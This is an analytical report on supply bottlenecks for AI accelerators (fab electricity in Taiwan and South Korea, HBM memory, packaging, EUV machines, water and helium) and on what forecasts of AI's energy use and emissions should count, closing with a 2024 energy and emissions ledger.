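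The law probably won't do much to close a long-term supply gap. Batteries don't generate electricity, so a company that chooses storage helps Taipower meet the evening peak but still takes all its energy from the grid. A fab that chooses gas turbines adds generating capacity but also burns more imported gas.

### South Korea's memory fabs

Most of the electricity used to make an accelerator's silicon goes into its memory, and Samsung and SK hynix make most of that memory in South Korea. Both are building chip plants at Yongin, south of Seoul. Under the government's plans, the two sites will need roughly 15 gigawatts once complete in the 2040s. At 80% of that load, they would use about 105 TWh a year, nearly as much as Taipower forecasts for Taiwan's whole chip industry in 2035.

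Seoul and its surroundings use far more electricity than they generate, and most spare capacity is on the coasts. The government plans about 3 gigawatts of gas plants near the fabs for the first phase and long transmission lines for the later phases. Local opposition has held up South Korean transmission lines for years, so the later phases seem more likely to be delayed than the first.

AI chips account for little of this load so far. Greenpeace estimated that making AI chips used 984 GWh of electricity in 2024, of which memory took between 550 and 600 GWh. The finished Yongin sites could use as much as memory did in about 40 hours. As in Taiwan, a power shortage would mostly affect the companies' other products, provided they kept making HBM, which sells for more.

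### Packaging, memory and machines

Packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2023 and 2024, but manufacturers can expand it quickly. TSMC was able to roughly triple its CoWoS packaging capacity during 2024 because interposers don't need the newest lithography machines and a packaging line can go into an existing building. Packaging can run short again whenever orders jump.

Memory production is harder to expand. At de Vries's yields, the memory in one H100 takes about 84 square centimetres of wafer, three times as much as the processor. HBM also competes with ordinary memory for space in the same fabs, and Micron, the American memory maker, has estimated that HBM needs about three times the wafer area for the same capacity. So when accelerator makers order more HBM, phone and laptop makers run short. In July 2026 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported that memory shortages were hurting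 shipments of parts for low-cost phones, and that suppliers expected a rebound in 2027. Memory's rising share of component costs is also consistent with a shortage.

Memory makers can shift only a limited amount of capacity before they need new fabs. SK hynix started building its first Yongin fab in early 2025 and planned to finish it in 2027, after which the company must install and tune the equipment.

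The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest layers come from one company, ASML of the Netherlands. AI chips need few of them. If each processor wafer goes through an EUV machine 14 times, and a machine averages 100 passes an hour including downtime, the 153,000 wafers for Nvidia's 2024 accelerators needed only two or three machines. ASML sold 44 that year.

Lithography isn't an obvious limit in 2026, because chipmakers can reassign the machines they already own, but it may well become one later in the decade if growth continues. Doubling the number of wafers every year would take about 150 EUV machines by 2030, or three and a half times as many as ASML sold in 2024, and newer nodes use more EUV layers.

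### Water and process gases

Taiwan's fabs have a better record on water than their reputation suggests. During the 2021 drought, the worst in decades, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland while the fabs kept running, partly on trucked-in water. TSMC reports no days of lost production from climate disasters in 2025. Both facts show that chipmakers get priority over other users, but that doesn't guarantee they will always have enough water. Reclaimed-water plants take a few years to build, about as long as a fab, so companies can plan the two together.

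Among the gases, helium looks most vulnerable. Fabs use it to cool wafers during etching and have no good substitute for many steps. Qatar extracts roughly a third of the world's supply as a by-product of natural gas, so a war that interrupts gas exports from the Gulf can also interrupt helium exports. Fabs keep stocks and recycle some of what they use. When supplies were short in the past, chipmakers generally outbid other buyers, because helium is a tiny part of a wafer's cost.

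### Which input runs short first

Companies can add some of these inputs within a year, but others take most of a decade. The main shortage next year may therefore differ from the one in 2030.

| What has to be added | Rough time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre power from on-site gas turbines | 4 months | xAI, 140 megawatts |
| Packaging capacity | 1 year | TSMC's CoWoS lines in 2024 |
| Restart of a closed nuclear plant | 2 years | Taiwan |
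| New memory fab | 2 to 3 years | SK hynix at Yongin |
| Grid connection for an American power plant | 4 to 5 years | Median in 2023 |

Memory seems to be the tightest constraint on buying accelerators in late 2026, though the evidence is partly indirect and power may stop companies without a connected site sooner. Suppliers expect more memory in 2027, but a power plant that joined an American grid queue today would not connect until mid-2031 if it waited 55 months, the 2023 median. So memory will probably limit growth first, and electricity for data centres will probably limit it for longer. Companies can shorten the wait for power by generating their own.

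None of these shortages comes from the energy needed to make a chip. The United States is short of electricity to run accelerators, and the scarce inputs in Asia are factory space and equipment.

### What it would take to delay frontier training by a year

Suppose a shortage permanently cuts the output of AI chips by a fraction *s* below its trend, while output keeps growing *g*-fold a year. A company then has to wait longer for any given number of chips:

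delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

Faster growth shortens the delay because the industry makes up what it lost sooner. The last column uses 4.5-fold growth, the rate Epoch AI found for compute used in leading training runs.

| Cut in AI chip output | Delay if output doubles yearly | Delay at 4.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 20% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
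| 78% | 26 months | 12 months |

A lasting one-year delay therefore requires a cut of at least half. Even a cut that large may delay frontier training by less than a year, because a company short of chips can train for longer or use machines that were serving users.

Embodied energy seems unlikely to cause a cut that large. A site with one gigawatt of computing equipment holds about 479,000 B200s. On Greenpeace's figures, making their silicon takes about 169 GWh, including about 74 GWh for the processors. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs use 74 GWh in a little over a day. The processors would have to take 35 times as much energy to make before one such site needed a tenth of the fabs' yearly electricity.

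If Taipower cut TSMC's power supply by 20% and the company reduced output of all its products equally, AI chip production would fall two to four months behind, based on the table's figures. TSMC would have a strong incentive to cut its cheaper chips first, which would shorten the delay, though a fab can't always switch a line from one product to another.

Three things could change this assessment. AI chipmaking could keep tripling every year until it used a large part of Taiwan's electricity, leaving few other products to cut. Governments could ration power to fabs in favour of households, although Taiwan favoured fabs when it rationed water in 2021. Or Taiwan could lose its fuel imports altogether. The island imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' worth of gas, so a blockade or a long interruption of shipping could stop the fabs. That could easily delay frontier training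 by a year. But it would do so even if each chip took a tenth of the energy to make, so this is a general risk to chip supply that doesn't depend on embodied energy.

### The net-energy argument

A more theoretical worry comes from research on solar power. A solar panel takes time to generate as much energy as was used to make it. If the industry grows fast enough, making new panels uses all the energy from existing ones, leaving none for other uses until growth slows. By analogy, much of the energy used for a fast-growing fleet of accelerators might go into making more of them.

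The share can be calculated with the formula for a growing fleet in a company's yearly inventory, using kWh in place of emissions:

manufacturing energy ÷ running energy = (*M* ÷ *U*) × *g* ÷ (1 − e^(−*gL*))

Here *M* is the energy needed to make one accelerator, *U* is the electricity it uses in a year, and *L* and *g* are defined as in the inventory formula. A B200 uses about 14,800 kWh a year, including its share of the site's electricity use. The table uses a six-year life and two values for *M*. The lower value, 2,000 kWh, is the high estimate for a chip and its share of a server. The higher value, 6,000 kWh, is an extreme figure that leaves room for the building and its power equipment.

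| Yearly growth of the fleet | Share of energy spent on manufacture, 2,000 kWh | Share at 6,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 6% | 15% |
| 2-fold | 9% | 22% |
| 3-fold | 13% | 31% |
| 4.5-fold | 17% | 38% |

Growth raises manufacturing's share of energy use several-fold, which partly supports the argument, but making chips still takes far less energy than running them. If each accelerator takes 6,000 kWh to make, the fleet would have to grow about 12-fold every year for the two to be equal. At 2,000 kWh, it would have to grow more than a thousandfold every year.

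Accelerators also differ from solar panels in that they generate no energy, so they always depend on outside power, whereas a solar industry needs it only when it uses more energy than it generates. The share of energy used for expansion would slow growth only if fabs and data centres drew on the same limited supply. Most fabs are in East Asia and the largest share of the data centres is in the United States, so a kWh saved in a Taiwanese fab can't run a server in Virginia. The overlap matters most where both are expanding, such as in Taiwan, where the energy authorities expect electricity use to grow faster in chipmaking than in AI data centres over the next decade.

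## What a forecast of AI's energy use should count

Taiwan's energy authorities expect both fabs and AI data centres to make energy demand grow, but forecasts of AI's energy use cover only one or the other, usually the data centres. Anyone who wants a full total has to combine figures that different people produced for different purposes, in terawatt-hours, gigawatts and tonnes of CO2e.

### What current forecasts include

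The best-known projections come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. They count the electricity used to run data centres, including cooling. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the IEA's figures for 2025 as 485 TWh for all data centres and 155 TWh for AI-focused ones. In the IEA's base case, these reach 945 TWh and 465 TWh in 2030. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's November 2026 outlook puts the 2030 total at about 1,000 TWh. Emissions would rise by 70% while electricity use doubles, so each kWh would cause about 15% less CO₂.

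The IEA also has four scenarios to 2035. As *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) describes them, Headwinds assumes slow growth in AI and weak investment, while Lift-Off assumes faster adoption than the base case. High Efficiency keeps the base case's demand for digital services but assumes those services need less energy. Electricity use in 2035 ranges from about 750 to 1,750 TWh across the four.

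Even estimates of past use differ. Our World in Data compares the IEA's 485 TWh with 788 TWh from S&P Global, a financial data company. Cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA excludes, probably explains more than half of the gap. S&P also estimates use from installed capacity, so its result depends on how heavily it assumes the machines are used.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates AI's electricity use site by site. It compiles a list of 9,946 data centres and uses public evidence, such as power capacity and liquid cooling, to identify those built for AI. The AI sites used 57.2 TWh in 2024, and the companies' published plans imply about 250 TWh in 2030. The estimate is probably low because it leaves out sites with too little public evidence, but it is raised by counting all the electricity at mixed sites,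 including the part that serves ordinary computing.

Epoch AI bases its 30-gigawatt estimate on chip sales. At average load, those chips would use about 147 TWh a year, compared with 263 TWh at full load. Even 147 TWh is too high for 2025, because companies received many of the chips during the year. If the fleet doubled that year, in line with the growth in data centre power that Ostrovsky reports, it would have used about 106 TWh in 2025.

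Greenpeace forecast the electricity needed to manufacture AI chips by combining electricity use per wafer with the consultancy McKinsey's forecast of chip demand. By 2030 the industry would need an extra 1.2 to 3.6 million logic wafers, 4.5 to 21 million memory wafers and 1.7 to 7.9 million flash storage wafers. Making them would take 11.6 to 37.2 TWh, compared with 0.98 TWh in 2024. The 2024 figure excludes flash storage and custom chips such as TPUs, so the apparent 12- to 38-fold rise is not like-for-like.

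TechInsights' *AI GPU Growth Directly Impacts Carbon Emission Growth through 2030* projects that emissions from making GPU-based accelerators will rise 16-fold, from 1.21 million tonnes CO2e in 2024 to 19.2 million in 2030. The firm has also published a 2024 figure of 1.8 million tonnes, which would grow to about 29 million by 2030 at the same rate. Greenpeace's highest figure for 2030 is 16.8 million tonnes, which is close to TechInsights' 19.2 million partly by coincidence. Greenpeace counts only emissions from electricity and includes flash storage, while TechInsights covers only accelerators.

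Allianz Trade's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* (2026) is one of the few assessments to count emissions from making data centres as well as running them. The credit insurer estimates that all data centres emitted 286 million tonnes in 2025, including 66 million from making hardware and constructing buildings. It says this total is 57% above the IEA's estimate, which implies an IEA figure of about 182 million. Manufacturing and construction account for 66 million of the 104 million tonne difference, and most of the rest comes from a higher estimate for electricity.

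| Forecast | What it counts | Recent year | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA base case | Electricity to run AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh (2025) | 465 TWh |
| Xie and colleagues | Electricity to run identified AI sites | 57 TWh (2024) | 250 TWh |
| Epoch AI | Full-load power of all AI chips sold | 30 GW (2025) | – |
| Greenpeace | Electricity to make AI chips | 0.98 TWh (2024) | 11.6–37.2 TWh |
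| TechInsights | Emissions from making GPU-based accelerators | 1.21 million tonnes (2024) | 19.2 million tonnes |
| Allianz Trade | Emissions from running and making all data centres | 286 million tonnes (2025) | 329–643 million tonnes |

Some analysts use all data centres as a stand-in for AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites published estimates of data centre emissions around 2020 that range from 38 to 330 million tonnes of CO2, then assigns 220 million tonnes to the AI sector in 2020. Xie and colleagues found that running AI sites emitted only 20.4 million tonnes in 2024, when AI was far larger.

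### Vanderbauwhede's worst case

Vanderbauwhede (2026), in *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres*, also models both running and making, and in his worst case the two cause emissions of the same order. He starts by fitting a logistic curve to each IEA scenario. Logistic growth is nearly exponential at first and then levels off:

electricity use in year *t* = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

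where *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets how steep the rise is, and *m* is the year of fastest growth. The fit is imperfect, which Vanderbauwhede attributes partly to the IEA not publishing its equations.

He converts electricity into emissions using the world's average grid, whose carbon intensity he says is falling by about 2.5% a year. He counts the building and cooling system, but not the power supplies, networks or roads that serve the site. He assumes servers last three years. His main addition to earlier models is to let the emissions from making each server change over time, and he plots low, middle and high projections of that change for each scenario.

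His curves start at about 250 TWh in 2020, close to the IEA's 270 TWh for all data centres that year, so they include email, video streaming and other services as well as AI.

The highest of his IEA-based curves reaches about 1,250 million tonnes CO2e in 2035, with data centres using 1,750 TWh of electricity. Dividing Allianz Trade's figure for electricity emissions by the IEA's 485 TWh gives an average of about 450 grams per kWh in 2025. If that average fell by 2.5% a year, it would be 350 grams in 2035, and running the data centres would emit about 610 million tonnes. The other 640 million tonnes would come from making hardware and buildings, which matches his description of the worst case.

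The growth formula for yearly inventories can test that result. For each kilowatt of average site power:

embodied ÷ operational = (*M* × *b*) ÷ (8,760 × *F*)

where *M* is the kilograms of CO2e emitted to make the hardware and site, *F* is the grid factor in kg per kWh, and 8,760 is the hours in a year. The term *b* is new capacity as a fraction of the running fleet, or *g* ÷ (1 − e^(−*gL*)). For a TPU v5p, *M* is 1,101 kg divided by 0.6 kilowatts, or about 1.8 tonnes per kilowatt. Jean Zay's H100 partition gives almost the same figure, although that count includes storage and leaves out the building.

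The Lift-Off scenario implies that electricity use grows by about 14% a year from 2025 to 2035. The table starts from the v5p's figure and changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions for 2035 | Embodied share of that year's emissions |
|---|---|
| Lift-Off growth, six-year life | 13% |
| Three-year life | 19% |
| Three-year life, embodied emissions per kilowatt rise 10% a year | 38% |
| The same, and the fleet grows 50% a year | 47% |
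| As in the 38% case, with a grid half as carbon-intensive | 56% |

Shortening the useful life to three years still leaves manufacturing emissions far below operating emissions. His highest curve implies about 8 tonnes of embodied emissions per kilowatt, more than four times Google's figure. Whether manufacturing emissions rise for a given amount of electricity use depends on whether embodied emissions per server grow faster than the power each server draws. If a server takes twice the emissions to make but also draws twice the power, half as many servers will use the same number of terawatt-hours, and total manufacturing emissions stay the same.

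The evidence on this trend is mixed. Google's figures did not rise, at about 2.4 tonnes per kilowatt for the v4i of 2020 and 2.3 for the v6e of 2024. The footprint per rated watt, calculated from Nvidia's figures, is about 21% larger for a 1,000-watt B200 than for a 700-watt H100, or 10% a year over roughly two years. The 38% row is based on that growth continuing for a decade, which is a long extrapolation from two products.

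A higher figure per kilowatt is partly justified because Vanderbauwhede's curves include ordinary servers, which draw less power relative to the emissions from making them. But 640 million tonnes is hard to reconcile with the chip forecasts. Even if the 58% annual growth in TechInsights' forecast continued until 2035, making GPU-based accelerators would emit about 190 million tonnes.

He also warns that AI data centres could use up the world's CO2 budget by 2040. The 1,250 million tonnes would be a little over 2% of today's global emissions, so his warning depends on growth well beyond the IEA's scenarios, a budget that shrinks sharply by then, or both.

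### Why training compute is a poor starting point

A single training run uses a very small share of AI's electricity, though forecasters often scale up from training runs because data on them is easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, took 0.31 TWh. Our World in Data compares this with the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used that year. The run's share was about 0.2%.

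Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Even if Grok 4's final run was only a tenth of xAI's research computing, the company's research would have used about 3 TWh, or 2% of AI's electricity. Much of AI's remaining electricity use was for serving users.

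Public estimates of training compute can also be wrong. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates for its models have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOPs to train. A run of 10^26 FLOPs would take 165 GWh at the v5p's measured 1.65 kWh per exaFLOP, or 57 GWh at Ironwood's 0.57 kWh.

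Anthropic's spending suggests much higher total electricity use. Its bill of almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 would pay for roughly 2.2 million B200s at about $18,100 each a year, and they would use about 33 TWh a year. The real total is probably lower, because the bill includes other infrastructure and cloud companies' margins. Even at half of 33 TWh, one run of 10^26 FLOPs would use about 1% of the electricity. A forecaster who scaled up from training runs could overestimate the energy for each run and still greatly underestimate the company's total.

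Extrapolating the growth in training compute overestimates energy use. Applying its 4.5-fold yearly growth to the 155 TWh of 2025 gives about 286,000 TWh in 2030, nine times the world's current electricity generation. Newer chips do more work per kWh, and Ostrovsky reports that the power required to train a frontier model has only doubled each year. Chip sales and data centre capacity are better starting points for a forecast because they include the machines used for experiments and for serving users.

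### A ledger for one year

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by keeping a ledger for each year, with energy and emissions in separate columns. The energy side needs four calculations:

running = average number of chips installed × measured power per chip × site overhead × 8,760 hours

making = chips bought × embodied energy per chip, including its share of the server

construction = new site capacity × embodied energy per kilowatt

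chips at the end of the year = chips at the start + chips bought − chips retired

Site overhead here means the energy used by everything around the chip, including the host server, cooling and power losses. The ledger counts manufacturing energy in the year of purchase, because that is when factories use it. Growth in purchases therefore raises the embodied share. The emissions column multiplies the running energy at each site by the local grid's emissions factor and uses published footprints for the rest.

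The best year to fill in is 2024, because it has separate estimates for running AI sites and for making chips. The entry for running sites is 57 TWh and 20.4 million tonnes, from Xie and colleagues. They multiplied each site's power by the hours in a year, its average load and, where needed, its PUE, and allowed for partly built projects and the time new sites took to fill up. The 13.8 gigawatts of capacity they identified would have used 121 TWh at full load, more than twice their estimate.

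Their range of 54.8 to 59.1 TWh is narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about which sites serve AI. A separate estimate from Epoch AI's chip sales data is about 53 TWh for 2024, if the installed chips doubled in both 2024 and 2025. For 2025, the IEA's figure is about 46% above the one based on chip sales, and a similar gap in 2024 would put the total near 80 TWh. The ledger therefore uses a range of 50 to 80 TWh.

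Greenpeace's 2024 count covers about four million accelerators and 0.98 TWh of electricity. The low estimate of 0.7 TWh assumes that TSMC's packaging capacity grew steadily through the year, and the high estimate includes packaging energy. The central emissions estimate of 1.21 million tonnes comes from TechInsights.

The host server adds about 300 kg CO2e per accelerator in Google's data and 350 kg in the French assessment. These figures imply about 1.3 million tonnes for four million accelerators. Scaling up the Kuma cluster's inventory, which includes storage and networks, would give 4.2 million tonnes.

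Construction emissions depend on how much power the new chips draw. If each accelerator draws 700 watts and average site power is 1.4 times chip power, four million accelerators need about 3.9 gigawatts. Making Jean Zay's cooling and power equipment emitted about 750 kg CO2e per kilowatt, and Google's data centre figure works out at about 1,200 kg per kilowatt, including the building. Construction therefore emitted about 3 to 5 million tonnes if every chip needed new space, and less if companies put some of them in existing buildings.

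No one has published direct figures for the energy used in making servers and in construction. The central estimates assume that half of the emissions from these sources come from energy use, at 0.45 kg per kWh, and the high estimates assume that all of them do. Most of the energy used in construction is heat from fuel, not electricity.

| Entry for 2024 | Energy (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes CO2e) |
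|---|---|---|
| Running the machines | 57 (50–80) | 20.4 (18–29) |
| Making accelerator chips | 1.0 (0.7–1.3) | 1.2 (0.5–1.8) |
| Making servers and other equipment | 1.4 (1.3–9) | 1.3 (1.2–4.2) |
| Construction | 4.4 (3–11) | 4 (3–5) |
| Total | 64 (55–101) | 27 (23–40) |

Using the central figures, manufacturing and construction account for about 11% of the energy and 24% of the emissions. Allianz Trade's embodied share for all data centres in 2025 is also about a quarter, although it used a different method and included ordinary computing. The main weakness is Greenpeace's chip count. If it missed as many accelerators as it included, the three embodied entries would double and make up about 19% of the energy and 39% of the emissions.

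The ledger omits chip retirements because there were too few to matter in 2024, when most of the chips were less than three years old.

### Which entries change the answer

Running energy matters most because its range spans 30 TWh, while the central estimates for the other three entries total only about 7 TWh. Better measurements of power and utilisation would therefore improve a forecast more than better data from chip factories. A quick forecast could leave out the energy for making accelerator chips, which is less than 2% of the total.

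The same is roughly true for 2030. In the IEA's base case, AI-focused data centres use 465 TWh that year, an average of 53 gigawatts. If the fleet grows about 25% a year and hardware lasts six years, companies would need to buy new hardware equal to 30% of the fleet that year. Making it would take about 26 TWh, assuming 1,000 kWh per accelerator and its share of a server, which is half the high estimate. If hardware lasted three years, it would take about 40 TWh. Adding these figures would raise the forecast by 6% or 9%, much less than the gap between the IEA's 465 TWh and the 250 TWh from Xie and colleagues.

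Emissions depend more on the grid and on the embodied entries. Xie and colleagues kept electricity use in 2030 the same and changed only governments' climate policies. In their scenarios, AI sites emitted 68.7 million tonnes under current policies and 48.3 million if grids were on course for net zero by 2050. A forecast in TWh would be the same in both cases.

A grid average also cannot account for power that companies generate themselves. Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply 20% of the electricity used by American AI sites in 2030, mostly from simple gas turbines. For the same amount of electricity, AI sites in Texas would emit about 10 million tonnes if they took all their power from the grid, but about 16 million with the gas generation that companies have planned.

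A forecast that omits embodied emissions misses a larger share of the total as grids get cleaner. In Allianz Trade's most ambitious case, data centres emit 329 million tonnes in 2030, and embodied emissions approach half of that. This implies about 160 million tonnes of embodied emissions, roughly 2.5 times the 66 million in 2025.

A forecast of when companies can train larger models should instead count the full-load power of sites with a working connection, because a company can't install more chips than its site can supply with electricity. Estimates of this vary widely. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue, while Xie and colleagues, who rely on documented projects, expect 35 gigawatts. If capacity doubled every year, growing from the lower figure to the higher would take about a year and a half.

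A forecast should also count chip deliveries, which depend on how long chips last. In the 2030 example, about a quarter of the accelerators companies buy would replace retired ones if chips last six years, and about half if they last three. Replacements add computation when the new chips are faster, but they use scarce memory and packaging capacity that could have gone into a larger fleet. Embodied energy can be left out of these forecasts because fab electricity is unlikely to limit chip output before memory or data centre power does.
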